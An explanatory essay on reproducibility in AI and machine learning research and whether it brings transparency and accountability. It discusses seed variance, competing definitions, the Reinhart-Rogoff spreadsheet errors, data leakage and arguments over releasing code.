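# Reproducibility as a means to transparency and accountability in AI and machine learning research

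## What reproducibility, transparency and accountability mean in AI research

Reproducibility in artificial intelligence (AI) research is the ability of independent investigators to reach the same conclusion as a published study by following what its authors documented. Most of the studies discussed here are in machine learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns a task from data. Most of them report a score, such as a new method answering 81 percent of test questions correctly where an older one answers 80 percent. Readers see that score, a description of the method and whatever else the authors chose to share. Many researchers want authors to share more because they think this would make research more transparent and authors easier to hold to account. Whether it would depends partly on how these terms are defined, and researchers use them inconsistently.

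### How a machine learning result comes about

To build a program that sorts photographs, researchers might split a set of labeled pictures at random into training, validation and test sets. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) gives a split of 60, 20 and 20 percent as an example. The program, or model, learns from the training set, and the researchers use the validation set to choose among versions of the model. They hold back the test set until the end, because a score on pictures the model has already seen would reveal little about how it handles new ones.

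Training starts from random values for the model's internal numbers, called weights. The program then goes through the training pictures in shuffled order and adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce mistakes. Training does not adjust certain settings, called hyperparameters, such as the size of each step or the number of layers in the network. Researchers tune these by training the model many times with different values and keeping the version that does best on the validation set. They run that version on the test set only after this tuning, and record its score. The randomness in training comes from a number generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. A run repeated with the same seed, software and machine should give the same result, while a new seed gives a somewhat different model and score.

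An undocumented choice at almost any of these points can change the score. Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and Coakley (2022), in *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning*, collected 41 such choices from the literature. Researchers make some of them deliberately, such as which measure of success to report, and others without noticing, such as which version of a software library is installed on their machine. Tuning deserves particular suspicion because researchers often tune their own method carefully but neglect to tune the baseline they compare it with, which makes the comparison unfair even if every number in the paper is accurate.

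Chance also affects benchmark results. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured its effect on five tasks by changing one source of randomness in training at a time and repeating the run 200 times for each. The choice of training examples contributed the most variance. The starting weights generally contributed less than half as much, and the order of the examples and the search for good hyperparameters each contributed about as much as the starting weights. The total variation was roughly as large as the improvement over the previous best result that a typical new paper reported.

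In a much more extreme case that appears often in this literature, Pham and colleagues trained a small image network 16 times in 2020 and got scores between 9 and 99 percent. Gundersen and colleagues describe the runs as identical, but Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar (2024), in *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?*, specify at one point that the random seeds differed, which makes the result less mysterious.

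Chance also affects tests of a finished language model, because the model usually picks its words partly at random. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models 20 times each and found that scores varied by 5 to 15 percentage points depending on the random seed, with the largest variation on the smallest mathematics tests. One of these tests has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds over three points. Running the same model on a different computing cluster changed its score by up to 8 points.

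An invented example shows what this does to a comparison. A team has a new method, A, and wants to know whether it beats the established method B. It trains and tests both with five different seeds:

| Seed | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 80 |
| 2 | 77 | 80 |
| 3 | 79 | 81 |
| 4 | 76 | 79 |
| 5 | 78 | 80 |
| Average | 78.2 | 80.0 |

If the team had stopped after seed 1, it could have truthfully reported that A wins by one point. Over five seeds, A loses by 1.8 points, but this finding is also a little uncertain because a standard test on the five differences narrowly misses significance at the usual 5 percent level.

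The results of real comparisons can also change from run to run. The developers of OpenRS, a family of small reasoning models, reported gains of 10 to 15 percent on several mathematics tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no statistically significant gain once they averaged over repeated runs. They recommend at least ten seeds for small tests. In *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), some small models matched or beat larger ones when the experimenters picked particular seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) acknowledges that it had ranked training recipes without checking whether the same recipe would score the same twice. A later check found that the variation between training runs was about twice the margin of error people usually quote, which is 3.4 points for a test of 1,000 questions.

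### Rerun, reimplementation and the quarrel over terms

Suppose an outsider wants to check the claim that A beats B. She can do a rerun, which means running the original team's code on their data to see whether she gets the reported numbers. With seed 1 she gets 81 and 80, so the claim seems to hold. Or she can attempt a reimplementation, which means writing new code from the paper's description and testing whether the result holds. Her program will draw different random numbers from the team's, so she may well find B ahead. She needs the team's artifacts for the rerun, meaning the code, data, trained model weights and logs behind the paper. She can do the reimplementation from a good description alone if she has to.

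Both count as attempts at reproducibility under the definition in Gundersen's *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020), which requires the same conclusion but not the same number. He distinguishes three degrees of closeness, which a later paper by Gundersen and colleagues illustrates with an old claim that one kind of neural network reads handwritten digits better than another. If the new experiment gives every image the same label as the original did, the outcome is reproducible. If the labels differ but the same comparison of error rates still favors the same network, the analysis is reproducible. If the investigators use a different measure and the same network still performs better, the interpretation is reproducible. Outsiders can test whether the outcome is reproducible, the strictest degree, only if the original researchers published the model's raw outputs, which just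 4 percent of AI studies did in a 2018 survey.

Gundersen also sorts reproducibility studies by what the original authors supplied: text alone, text and code, text and data, or all three. The more the authors share, the easier it is to get their result again, but the less the repetition proves, since it may repeat their mistakes too. In Gundersen's view, having a second team run the same program on the same hardware only changes who pushes the button and has little if any value. He does allow that a different computer with different supporting software introduces some variation, which can matter, given the shifts of up to 8 points between computing clusters.

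Other writers use these words differently. Desai and colleagues cite an existing classification with three camps. The first treats "reproducibility" and "replicability" as synonyms. The second uses "reproducing" for regenerating the results from the original data and code, and "replicating" for getting similar findings from new data. The third swaps those two meanings. Desai and colleagues propose using "reproducibility" for both kinds of check, calling it dependent when it uses the original code and data and independent when it uses a reimplementation. This is close to the distinction between rerun and reimplementation. They also describe a research group that had defined reproducibility in terms of the original code and data. In one case the group found these incomplete or wrong, wrote new code and obtained the original result, but had to concede that this did not meet its definition.

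The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, has been in two of these camps. It awards badges to papers whose results other people have confirmed. Until May 2020, a result was "replicated" if another team obtained it with the original authors' artifacts and "reproduced" if that team built its own. According to ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), ACM then swapped the two definitions, on the advice of a standards body, to match usage in the rest of science. It left the older badges unchanged and marked them version 1.0, so the same word on an ACM paper can have either meaning, depending on the badge's date.

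Researchers still define reproducibility differently despite the change. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, deliberately keep the older sense, in which reproducing a finding requires independent artifacts and a modified method or dataset. In social science, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, use the term to mean that the same analysis of the same data gives the same result. Some studies fit neither ACM definition. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) concerns experiments on large language models that companies run on their own servers. If a company changes its model between the original study and the repeat, the second team is not using quite the same system, but it has not built an independent one either.

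### How the concern reached AI

Psychologists and biomedical researchers debated reproducibility before AI researchers did. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams recount the two best-known projects. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration reported on its repeats of 100 psychology studies: 36 percent gave a statistically significant result in the original direction, and the effects were about half as large. An eight-year project in cancer biology set out to repeat 193 experiments from prominent papers, and in the 50 it managed to repeat, the effects were 85 percent smaller on average. Results remain poor in neighboring fields. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports success for 151 of 274 claims, though thirteen ways of judging success in the same study gave rates from 28.6 to 74.8 percent. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*,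 concludes that one original study and one repeat are often not enough to judge whether a replication succeeded. By 2018 researchers were writing of a reproducibility crisis in AI as well, even though machine learning experiments are programs that anyone can in principle run again. This followed failed or inconsistent repeats in several areas and a survey that found incomplete documentation at leading conferences.

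Journals and conferences responded with guidelines, often as a checklist that authors fill in when they submit. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues, 2024) gives a representative account of this guidance. Authors should specify the model and every step of training, define their measures of success, and report averages and variation instead of the best run. They should share code that includes the tuning, the seeds and the baselines, name the hardware and software versions, and supply the data with its exact splits and a record of how they prepared it. A recent project in psychology suggests that the record of data preparation matters. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports that when teams reran 64 articles, 58.2 percent were fully reproducible from the authors'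 final dataset and only 28.4 percent from the raw data. Sharing is only part of what is needed. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also stresses careful method and honest reporting of variability, and the team with method A could have published every file and still used too few seeds.

### Transparency and accountability

Transparency means making a study's process and materials open to inspection by outsiders, whether or not anyone inspects them. It comes in degrees. A paper with code is more transparent than a paper alone, and one that also includes data and logs is more transparent still.

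Accountability is a relation between people or organizations. The usual source is Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration who was writing about the European Union. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he complains that the word has become a dustbin for good intentions and proposes a narrow sense, in which an actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum may be a person or a body such as a court or a parliament. It can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) notes that writers on algorithms have widely adopted this model, and adds that those called to account may also deflect the demand or refuse it.

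Some scholars think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough for accountability, without consequences. Bovens disagrees. He thinks an actor who cannot face sanctions is only providing information, without commitment. But in his view the forum does not have to punish anyone, or have the power to do so itself. An ombudsman usually has no formal sanctions and can still secure redress, and damage to a reputation counts as a consequence. The obligation to explain can also be informal, which matters for research because custom sets much of what authors owe their readers.

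In research, the actor is an author or the author's laboratory. The forum is harder to identify. Reviewers, editors, employers and funders can all demand explanations at some stage, but a stranger who downloads the code after publication usually cannot. The team in the invented example could be fully transparent, posting the logs of all five seeds, and never have to explain to anyone why its paper mentions only the first. An employer might also question the team closely and discipline it without making any files public.

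Bovens considers openness a very important precondition of accountability but not a sufficient one, because it need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. In AI research, the dispute is over whether openness leads to accountability. Hardly anyone doubts that sharing code and data makes a study more transparent. Advocates of reproducibility also expect that some outsiders will check claims once they can, and that authors who know this will take more care and answer for their errors. Skeptics reply that accountability also requires someone to do the checking and consequences for the authors when a result fails, and that sharing files guarantees neither.

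## The case that reproducible research makes researchers answerable

Advocates of reproducibility answer skeptics by arguing that when researchers document a study, outsiders can inspect and test it. Some of those tests expose errors, and authors who expect exposure take more care. This works without anyone checking every paper, just as the chance of a tax audit gives everyone a reason to keep receipts even though inspectors examine only a small share of returns.

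### From documentation to care

The step from documentation to inspection is almost a matter of logic, because nobody can examine a choice that was not recorded. In the invented comparison of methods A and B, a reader who sees only the score from seed 1 cannot know that four other runs exist. The step from inspection to testing is almost as direct, since an outsider with the team's artifacts and a suitable computer can attempt a rerun, though whether she will is an empirical question.

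Documentation also helps to settle who is at fault when a test fails, which may be the advocates' best argument. Suppose an outsider reimplements method A from a short description and finds that method B performs better. A's authors can reply that she must have left something out, and she cannot show otherwise. If she has their code, she can point to the line where the two programs differ and ask them to justify it, which is harder to deflect than a general complaint.

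The remaining steps are empirical. Tests expose only some errors, and a rerun, for instance, catches only reported numbers that do not match the code. Authors have a reason to take care only if they expect their errors to be exposed and would suffer as a result.

*AI Research is not Magic, it has to be Reproducible and Responsible* (Hrckova, Renoux and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 28 AI doctoral students from 13 European countries. Doctoral students do much of the work of repeating published results. Students in four of the 11 interview groups complained of serious bugs or missing parts in published code, and students in two groups said that code did not match the paper, so access to code does expose errors. One student thought that finding a failure was "good for science, even if it is embarrassing for an individual". Another described a published model whose input included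 the correct answers. Nobody had raised the problem, and the paper remained published. Some students also admitted that they had little motivation to document their own code carefully, because reviewers did not require it. A sample of 28 cannot show how common any of this is, but it suggests that errors are found more readily than authors answer for them.

### The argument for practitioners

Bellogín and Said (2021) make this argument in detail for working researchers in *Improving Accountability in Recommender Systems Research Through Reproducibility*. Recommender systems suggest films, songs or products based on what people have rated or used before. Researchers mostly compare these systems by accuracy scores, but readers often cannot tell how researchers obtained the scores in a paper. A researcher who reimplements an older method and gets a different score does not know whether the original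 paper omitted a detail or she misread it.

Bellogín and Said take accountability to mean accepting responsibility for one's actions and decisions. They call research accountable when its authors answer for the results and can regenerate them in a fixed, guided way, so that others can audit them. A reproducible setup guarantees that an audit is possible. When a paper is hard to reproduce, people doubt its conclusions, and its authors can no longer credibly take responsibility for them. Documentation also helps the researchers themselves, because they can go back to a complete record of their own experiment.

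The workflow that Bellogín and Said propose has six stages, and authors should report what they did at each:

1. Dataset collection. Authors explain where the data came from and what anyone removed. MovieLens 20M, a public set of film ratings, includes only people who rated at least 20 films, so a result on it may not hold for newcomers.
2. Data splitting. Authors state how they divided the ratings into training and test sets. A split by date resembles real use, because the program must predict later choices from earlier ones. Two of the software packages that Bellogín and Said examined draw a new split on every run unless the user sets a seed.
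3. Recommendation. Authors specify the algorithm exactly, since its name may not be enough. At least three formulas go by the name of user-based nearest neighbors, a method that predicts a person's rating from the ratings of similar people.
4. Candidate item filtering. Authors say which items the program had to rank. Ranking only the films that a person went on to rate is much easier than ranking the whole catalog.
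5. Evaluation. Authors define the measure of success, including what happens when the program makes no prediction.
6. Statistical testing. Authors name the test and the data they applied it to, and give averages, variation and sample sizes.

A toy example shows how the handling of missing predictions can change which program wins. One program predicts four ratings with an average error of 0.75 points. Another predicts only two of the four. If the evaluator ignores the gaps, the second program's error is 0.50 and it wins. If she counts each gap as a prediction of zero, its error is 1.75 and it loses. If she fills each gap with a middling rating of 3, its error is 0.25 and it wins again.

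Bellogín and Said found the same problem in real software when they ran the same algorithms in two packages, LensKit and RankSys. On a set of film ratings, one algorithm scored 0.954 out of 1 in LensKit and 0.100 in RankSys when each package used its own evaluation. On a music dataset, RankSys produced no score because its formula used the number of times a person had played something as an exponent, which made the numbers too large to handle. They then evaluated both packages with a single procedure on data from the review site Yelp. LensKit scored higher, 0.896 to 0.882, when the programs ranked only items that each person had rated in the test set. RankSys scored higher, 0.029 to 0.000, when they ranked all the items that the person had not already rated.

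Bellogín and Said give good evidence that nobody can compare two recommender systems fairly without knowing what happened at every stage, but their evidence about accountability is weaker. They conclude that reproducible research will give us accountable recommender systems, but their definition already treats research as accountable partly because others can audit it. The workflow provides the materials for an audit, which does not answer the skeptics. They also concede that a result can be perfectly reproducible and still flawed if the evaluation was poor. The critic Tianqi Kou makes a similar objection, that getting the same score is different from being able to make the same claim. Tools are also a problem. None of the seven popular packages they reviewed covered all six stages, and RiVal, an evaluation tool from their own earlier work that did, has not been actively developed since 2015.

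### The argument for science and the public purse

Gundersen wrote *Improving reproducibility of artificial intelligence research to increase trust and productivity* for the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, and addresses it to governments, which pay for much research. He argues that reducing the number of false results would make science more productive, because scientists build on earlier results, and would increase public trust in science, which he says is in decline. He adds that transparent research is easier to trust because the researchers have nothing to hide. He proposes, as an achievable goal, reducing the number of irreproducible AI studies to the level of physics, which he regards as the science with the fewest false findings.

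The claim about productivity is plausible if checking research takes less work than it saves, though Gundersen estimates neither amount. He offers no data for the claim about trust, and a run of well-publicized failures might lower public trust before raising it. He also repeats a suggestion that 70 percent of AI research is irreproducible, but he cites a general essay on false research findings, which did not measure AI research.

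The essay also cites a survey of papers from leading AI conferences, in which only 6 percent explicitly stated their research questions and 5 percent their hypotheses. If authors never say what result would count against their method, it is hard to hold them accountable when someone else's test of it goes badly.

Gundersen sorts the causes of irreproducible results into six groups: study design, randomness in the algorithm, software and hardware, data, evaluation, and documentation. He argues that publishing code and data often fixes poor documentation and can make the other problems easier to find, but does not remove them. If researchers chose their datasets because their method did well on them, a rerun will give the same favorable results. A biased dataset can also mislead everyone who uses it. In one case he cites, a system failed to recognize some coffee mugs because their handles pointed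 in a different direction.

Even so, he thinks funding agencies should require researchers to share code and data. His main practical reason is that sharing lets other people check a study with less effort, a modest claim that is probably correct. He thinks government agencies in particular should require sharing because the public has paid for the work. In 2021 the OECD countries widened their recommendation on access to publicly funded research data to include algorithms, models and software.

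### The argument for policymakers

Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams are concerned with governments as readers of research. They define a field's signal-to-noise ratio as the ratio of papers with genuine, reproducible findings to papers with irreproducible ones. They believe that this ratio is unnecessarily low in AI and that the speed of publication makes the problem more urgent. Researchers in information and computer science published about 819,000 papers in 2024, 72 percent more than in 2019, while output in biomedical and clinical research grew by 26 percent.

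Publishing more papers would not by itself lower the proportion that are sound, but it would give a government's advisers more unsound papers to avoid. If 40% of papers are sound, going from 100 papers to 200 raises the number of unsound ones from 60 to 120. The proportion could also fall if overworked reviewers became less careful. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams do not measure this proportion. They place each field on a chart of reproducibility using their own judgment, earlier surveys and replication projects, and they describe the chart as indicative.

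Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams worry most that companies could exploit the confusion. A company that builds an AI system knows much more about it than a regulator does. The regulator can use independent research to check the company's claims, but only if that research is reliable. Otherwise the company can choose whichever findings suit it, and the regulator will struggle to contradict them. They call this regulatory capture through asymmetric information, meaning that a regulator ends up serving an industry because the industry knows more. They also describe a feedback loop in which policymakers do not demand better research, so their advisers misjudge the risks and recommend ineffective policies, which again fail to hold AI research to account. To break the loop, they want governments to mandate reproducibility standards, at least for research used in policy.

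They propose three remedies. One is preregistration, which means publishing the hypothesis and the planned experiment before running it, so that reviewers can tell a prediction from an explanation invented afterwards. If the team with methods A and B had registered a plan to use five seeds, it could not have quietly reported only the first. Researchers in other fields who have tried preregistration generally recommend it, although some find that it adds stress and lengthens projects.

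The second remedy is adequate statistical power, which means collecting enough observations to detect a real difference. AI researchers seldom depend on human volunteers, so they can often get more observations by running more experiments. With more seeds, the team could have found out whether its 1.8-point loss was real. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams suggest that public computing centers could supply the machines.

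They also want researchers to publish negative results. The finding that A does not beat B would probably have gone unpublished, because journals prefer positive results and researchers seldom cite negative ones. A few workshops have started to invite papers that report them.

### The Reinhart and Rogoff case

Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams use an example from economics to show how unreliable research can affect policy. In *Growth in a Time of Debt*, Reinhart and Rogoff (2010) sorted the years from 1946 to 2009 in 20 advanced economies into four groups by the ratio of public debt to gross domestic product (GDP), then compared economic growth across the groups. Average growth was about 3 to 4 percent a year in the three groups with lower debt, but −0.1 percent when debt exceeded 90 percent of GDP. Median growth, which extreme years affect less, was about one percentage point lower above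 that threshold.

Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to repeat this and could not. The economists had put their data online, but not the exact series, years and methods they had used. Herndon's professor, Robert Pollin, remembered first thinking, "He's got to be wrong," according to the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013). In April 2013 Reinhart and Rogoff sent Herndon their working spreadsheet, which showed why the results differed.

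In *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013) put average growth above the threshold at 2.2 percent. They found that a formula in the spreadsheet stopped five rows early, leaving out five countries. Reinhart and Rogoff had also omitted several early postwar years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, and had given every country equal weight regardless of how many years it spent above the threshold. New Zealand's single year, in which its economy shrank by 7.6 percent, therefore counted as much as Britain's 19 years. The table shows how each choice affects the result.

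| Calculation | Average growth with debt above 90% of GDP |
|---|---|
| All available data, every year counting equally | 2.2% |
| Formula error only | 1.9% |
| Omitted years only | 1.9% |
| Equal weight per country only | 1.9% |
| Omitted years and equal weight per country | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.0% |
| All three, plus a copying error for New Zealand | −0.1% |

The famous spreadsheet error explains little of the gap by itself. Most of the gap comes from the omitted years and the weighting combined, and economists can reasonably disagree about the weighting. Herndon and colleagues accept that 19 consecutive British years may not deserve 19 times the weight of one year in New Zealand, but they object that Reinhart and Rogoff never explained their choice.

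Reinhart and Rogoff replied in the New York Times and published corrections. They admitted the spreadsheet error and accepted that growth does not fall sharply at a clear threshold, but they defended their weighting. In their corrected figures, median growth fell from 2.9 percent to 2.5 percent as debt passed 90 percent of GDP, where they had originally reported a fall to 1.6 percent. Some link between debt and growth remained, but the economist Rodrik notes in *The Provisional Nature of Economic Research* that slow growth may cause high debt and not the reverse.

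This case is about as good an example of documentation leading to accountability as advocates could hope for. Outsiders got the file, found the errors and said so in public, and two eminent professors had to explain themselves. It also shows how much depends on which files researchers share, since Herndon had been unable to reproduce the results from the public data.

The policy harm is harder to trace, and Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams get part of it wrong. They quote Reinhart and Rogoff's paper as finding that growth declines once external debt reaches 60 percent of GDP, and mention an argument that eurozone governments used this evidence to support a treaty limiting debt to 60 percent. But that finding concerns what emerging economies, including their private firms, owe abroad, and Reinhart and Rogoff say they could not calculate such a threshold for advanced countries. They also refer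 to 60 percent as an existing European criterion, so the limit cannot have come from their paper.

Politicians used the 90 percent figure. It was the only evidence on debt and growth in Republican Paul Ryan's 2013 budget plan, which the US House of Representatives passed. George Osborne quoted it before the 2010 election that made him Britain's finance minister (Central Banking, *High debt heralds new rate policy*). In *How the Case for Austerity Has Crumbled*, the economist Krugman (2013) thought the paper might have had more immediate influence on public debate than any earlier economics paper.

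The paper may not have caused austerity, meaning cuts in public spending and tax increases to reduce deficits. Krugman dates the turn to austerity to a meeting of finance ministers in early February 2010, only weeks after Reinhart and Rogoff released their findings. He also points to the Greek debt crisis, another flawed paper that made spending cuts look harmless, and the many powerful people who wanted cuts anyway. Skidelsky (2010), in *Do not rush to switch off the life support*, notes that Osborne also quoted a Bank for International Settlements report on the dangers of debt. The Economic Policy Institute's *Reinhart and Rogoff couldn’t justify austerity before it was debunked* calls the paper an "expedient fig leaf". Two economists published serious objections to it in July 2010, without needing the spreadsheet, but according to Krugman the objections had little impact.

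Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams cite research that links British austerity to hundreds of thousands of excess deaths. Even if that link is sound, it does not show how many of the cuts depended on this paper, and the timing suggests that many would have happened without it.

### Whether AI research is in the same position

Like the results of many AI papers, the debt paper's headline number depended on choices that readers could not see. The comparison between LensKit and RankSys similarly depended on which items the programs had to rank. In both cases, an outsider with the right files could find the decisive choice but could not determine from those files which choice was correct.

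Other features of the Reinhart and Rogoff case apply less well to AI. A spreadsheet runs on any laptop, while retraining a large model may cost more than an outsider can pay. Reinhart and Rogoff sent their file when Herndon asked for it, but a company with trade secrets might refuse. The correction took three years, by which time the models in a typical AI paper would be obsolete. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams also take their examples of harm from economics and medicine and describe no AI paper that misled a government in this way, so we can still only guess how large the danger is in AI.

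Their three remedies also don't fit the case especially well. Preregistration would have been hard to enforce, because the economists could have looked at the historical data first. They could hardly have increased statistical power, because only ten of the countries had passed the threshold in the whole period. AI researchers can do this more easily, by running more experiments. Access to the working spreadsheet exposed the errors, and sharing such files is not one of the three remedies, although Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams do mention that economists now put more emphasis on it.

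The case also shows a weakness in the signal-to-noise ratio, which counts every paper equally. The harm Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams describe came from one paper that influential people wanted to believe. A government that wants to avoid a repeat would probably gain more by having someone check the few studies it relies on than by trying to improve hundreds of thousands of others. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams allow for this when they suggest that mandates might cover only research used for policy. Such checks can be quick if the files are available. Herndon and his professors posted their critique eleven days after the spreadsheet arrived.

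## The objection that repeating a number makes no one answerable

Herndon found the mistake in Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet by reading the formula. If he had only recalculated the spreadsheet, he would presumably have got the published figure again. Several critics think that advocates of reproducibility overlook this difference between repeating a calculation and checking it. They deny that getting the same number twice shows that a claim is true, or makes its authors answer for it, though they don't object to researchers sharing their files.

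### Repeating an experiment and repeating a result

By 2009 many machine learning researchers wanted authors to submit all their code and data with each paper, so that others could repeat the experiments exactly. Drummond (2009), in *Replicability is not Reproducibility*, objected that scientists mean something else by reproducing a result. He calls exact repetition "replicability" and considers it the weakest confirmation a result can get. For him, reproducing a result requires changing the experiment, and the more a researcher changes, the stronger the new evidence.

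His example is the speed of light. In the 1670s the astronomer Rømer noticed that the timing of eclipses of Jupiter's moon Io depended on where the Earth was in its orbit, and concluded that light takes time to travel. Many people preferred explanations based on Jupiter's orbit and its interaction with its moons, and could have explained away an exact repeat of Rømer's observations the same way. More than fifty years later, Bradley persuaded most scientists that Rømer was right by studying small shifts in the apparent positions of stars, which did not depend on Jupiter.

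In an online debate in July 2009, Drummond gave the example of early machine learning experiments suggesting that a program can classify better if it also learns from unlabeled examples. In his view, rerunning those experiments would add no support for this idea, while trying it with other algorithms and data would. He concedes that a rerun can confirm that the authors did what they reported. But he sees this as policing against fraud, which he thinks is too rare to justify the extra work for authors and reviewers.

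Drummond is right that a successful rerun proves little. In the invented comparison of methods A and B, a rerun with seed 1 will always put A ahead. But he underrates failed reruns. When asked during the debate what researchers meant by complaining that experiments were not replicable, Drummond answered that they got different results from those reported. An honest mistake can cause that as easily as fraud can. Soeren Sonnenburg, one of the advocates Drummond was answering, said he had often struggled simply to replicate results.

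Advocates can also reply that shared files are useful for more than reruns. Barba (2022) argues in *Defining the role of open source software in research reproducibility* that outsiders need the data, code and computing environment to retrace how the authors got their results. Someone who retraces the steps may notice a faulty step, as Herndon did.

Drummond wanted a leading journal to start a letters section where researchers could argue about each other's results. This suggestion has more to do with accountability than with evidence, because the section would be what Bovens calls a forum. Drummond mentions a dispute in which one group of researchers publicly questioned another's results, and he thinks the public exchange dealt with it well enough without exact records of the experiment.

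### Data leakage

Data leakage happens when information from the test data reaches the model during training and makes its score too high. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* compares it to giving away the answers before an exam. A leaky result can pass every rerun, as another invented example shows.

Researchers test a program that detects a disease on 100 patients. Because of duplicate records, 20 of these patients are also in the training set, and the program has memorized them. The researchers compare the program with a simple rule that doctors already use. The rule involves no training, so it cannot have memorized any patients.

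| Patients in the test set | Program correct | Simple rule correct |
|---|---|---|
| 20 also in the training set | 20 | 13 |
| 80 new | 48 | 52 |
| All 100 | 68 | 65 |

The researchers truthfully report that the program is right 68 percent of the time and the rule 65 percent. An outsider who runs their code with the same data and seed will get the same figures every time. But on new patients the program is right only 60 percent of the time and the rule 65 percent, so a hospital would do better with the rule. A reimplementation might not reveal this either, because a new program that uses the same records can memorize the same 20 patients.

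Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, looked for this error in other sciences that use machine learning, such as medicine and political science. They found 22 papers by researchers who had reported leakage in their own fields, covering 17 fields and 294 affected papers in total. By May 2024, Princeton University's running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 30 fields and 648 affected papers. Roth (2026) still cites that total in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*. These totals are not error rates, and the individual reviews differ widely: one found problems in 156 of 171 law papers, and another in 18 of 122 neuroimaging papers.

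Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage, which fall into three groups. Researchers may fail to keep the training and test sets apart, as with the duplicated patients. They may give the model information it should not have, as in a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. Or they may use test data that do not represent the cases their claim is about, for instance by testing a forecasting model on events earlier than those in its training data.

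By Gundersen's definition, the result about the 100 patients is reproducible because an outsider who follows the documentation reaches the same conclusion. Kapoor and Narayanan use a stricter definition, which requires researchers to make their code and data available and to have analyzed the data correctly. Under this definition, a result caused by a bug does not count as reproducible, but a checker has to judge the analysis, which is much harder than comparing two numbers.

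Kapoor and Narayanan checked research on predicting civil wars for leakage themselves. From 124 papers, they selected the 12 that predicted civil wars, tested those predictions on separate data and shared their complete code and data. Four of the 12 claimed that complex machine learning models outperform logistic regression, a much older statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in those four, all from leading journals, and in none of the other eight. After they corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the four papers. In the fourth, the complex models' lead fell from 0.14 to 0.01 on a measure called AUC, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect ranking.

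Advocates of sharing can fairly count this as a success. According to Princeton University, nobody could have caught these errors by reading the papers, so the shared files were essential. Kapoor and Narayanan do not assume that working code is correct, but they point out that it saves a checker the time of getting a program running. They also propose a 21-question form on which authors argue that their model has no leakage, and they admit that nobody can verify the answers without the code and data. Three of the four papers' authors responded to drafts of the critique, and Kapoor and Narayanan thank them for being quick and helpful. But only authors who had shared everything risked being caught, and the list of 12 did not include those who kept their code private.

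In other cases, a careful reader can find errors from the paper alone. In *The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation*, Khan, Sweet and colleagues (2025) reviewed 101 papers that try to recognize emotions from recordings of brain activity. Working mostly from the text, they judged that nearly 87 percent contained at least one of four serious errors. The most common was cutting each one-minute recording into short pieces and dividing those pieces between the training and test sets, which lets the program recognize the recording instead of the emotion. Khan and colleagues got nearly 100 percent accuracy when they did this with one-second pieces, but about 52 percent, barely better than chance, when they kept the pieces of each recording together.

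They also attached electrodes to a watermelon and gave the recordings random labels. Their program guessed the labels correctly 50.5 percent of the time when tuned properly and 77.6 percent when tuned on the test data. Khan and colleagues blame peer reviewers for missing such errors. They also want all code to be public, and found working links in only eight of the 101 papers, though they offer their own code only on request. More openness would have helped in this field, but much of the evidence was already in the papers that reviewers approved.

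Many leaks do less damage. In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, Sharma (2026) deliberately introduced five kinds of leak into tests on eight datasets. Copying a fifth of the test cases into the training set, the same share as in the invented example, raised AUC by an average of 0.015. Using test labels to turn categories into numbers raised it by 0.024. Rescaling the data before splitting them made almost no difference. Roth ran similar experiments on 2,047 datasets and found that reporting the best of ten random seeds raised AUC by an average of 0.045, but the effect disappeared on datasets of 5,000 cases or more.

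### Whether released code makes papers worse

Raff and Farris (2022) go further than Drummond in *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility* and argue that released code can do harm. They call this an academic moral hazard. Moral hazard usually means that people take less care when something, such as insurance, protects them from the consequences. An author who releases code can leave awkward details out of the paper and still gain users and citations. Reviewers can run the code, see that it works and never check whether it does what the paper describes.

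If the authors withhold the code, anyone who wants to use the method has to reimplement it. Raff and Farris think this would filter out methods that do not work and pressure authors to explain themselves. It would also produce independent programs, which they value because programmers make mistakes. They cite work from the 1990s in which separate programs for the same algorithm, given the same inputs, agreed to only one significant figure. Rerunning any one of them would not have revealed the disagreement.

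Raff and Farris's main example is word2vec, an influential method from 2013 that turns words into lists of numbers. Researchers studied it for years using the original program or direct translations of it. Nobody publicly documented until 2019 that the program performs different steps from those described in the paper, so nobody could have reproduced the method from the paper. Raff and Farris suspect that if the code had not been available, failed attempts to reproduce the method would have forced its authors to find and correct the mismatch much sooner.

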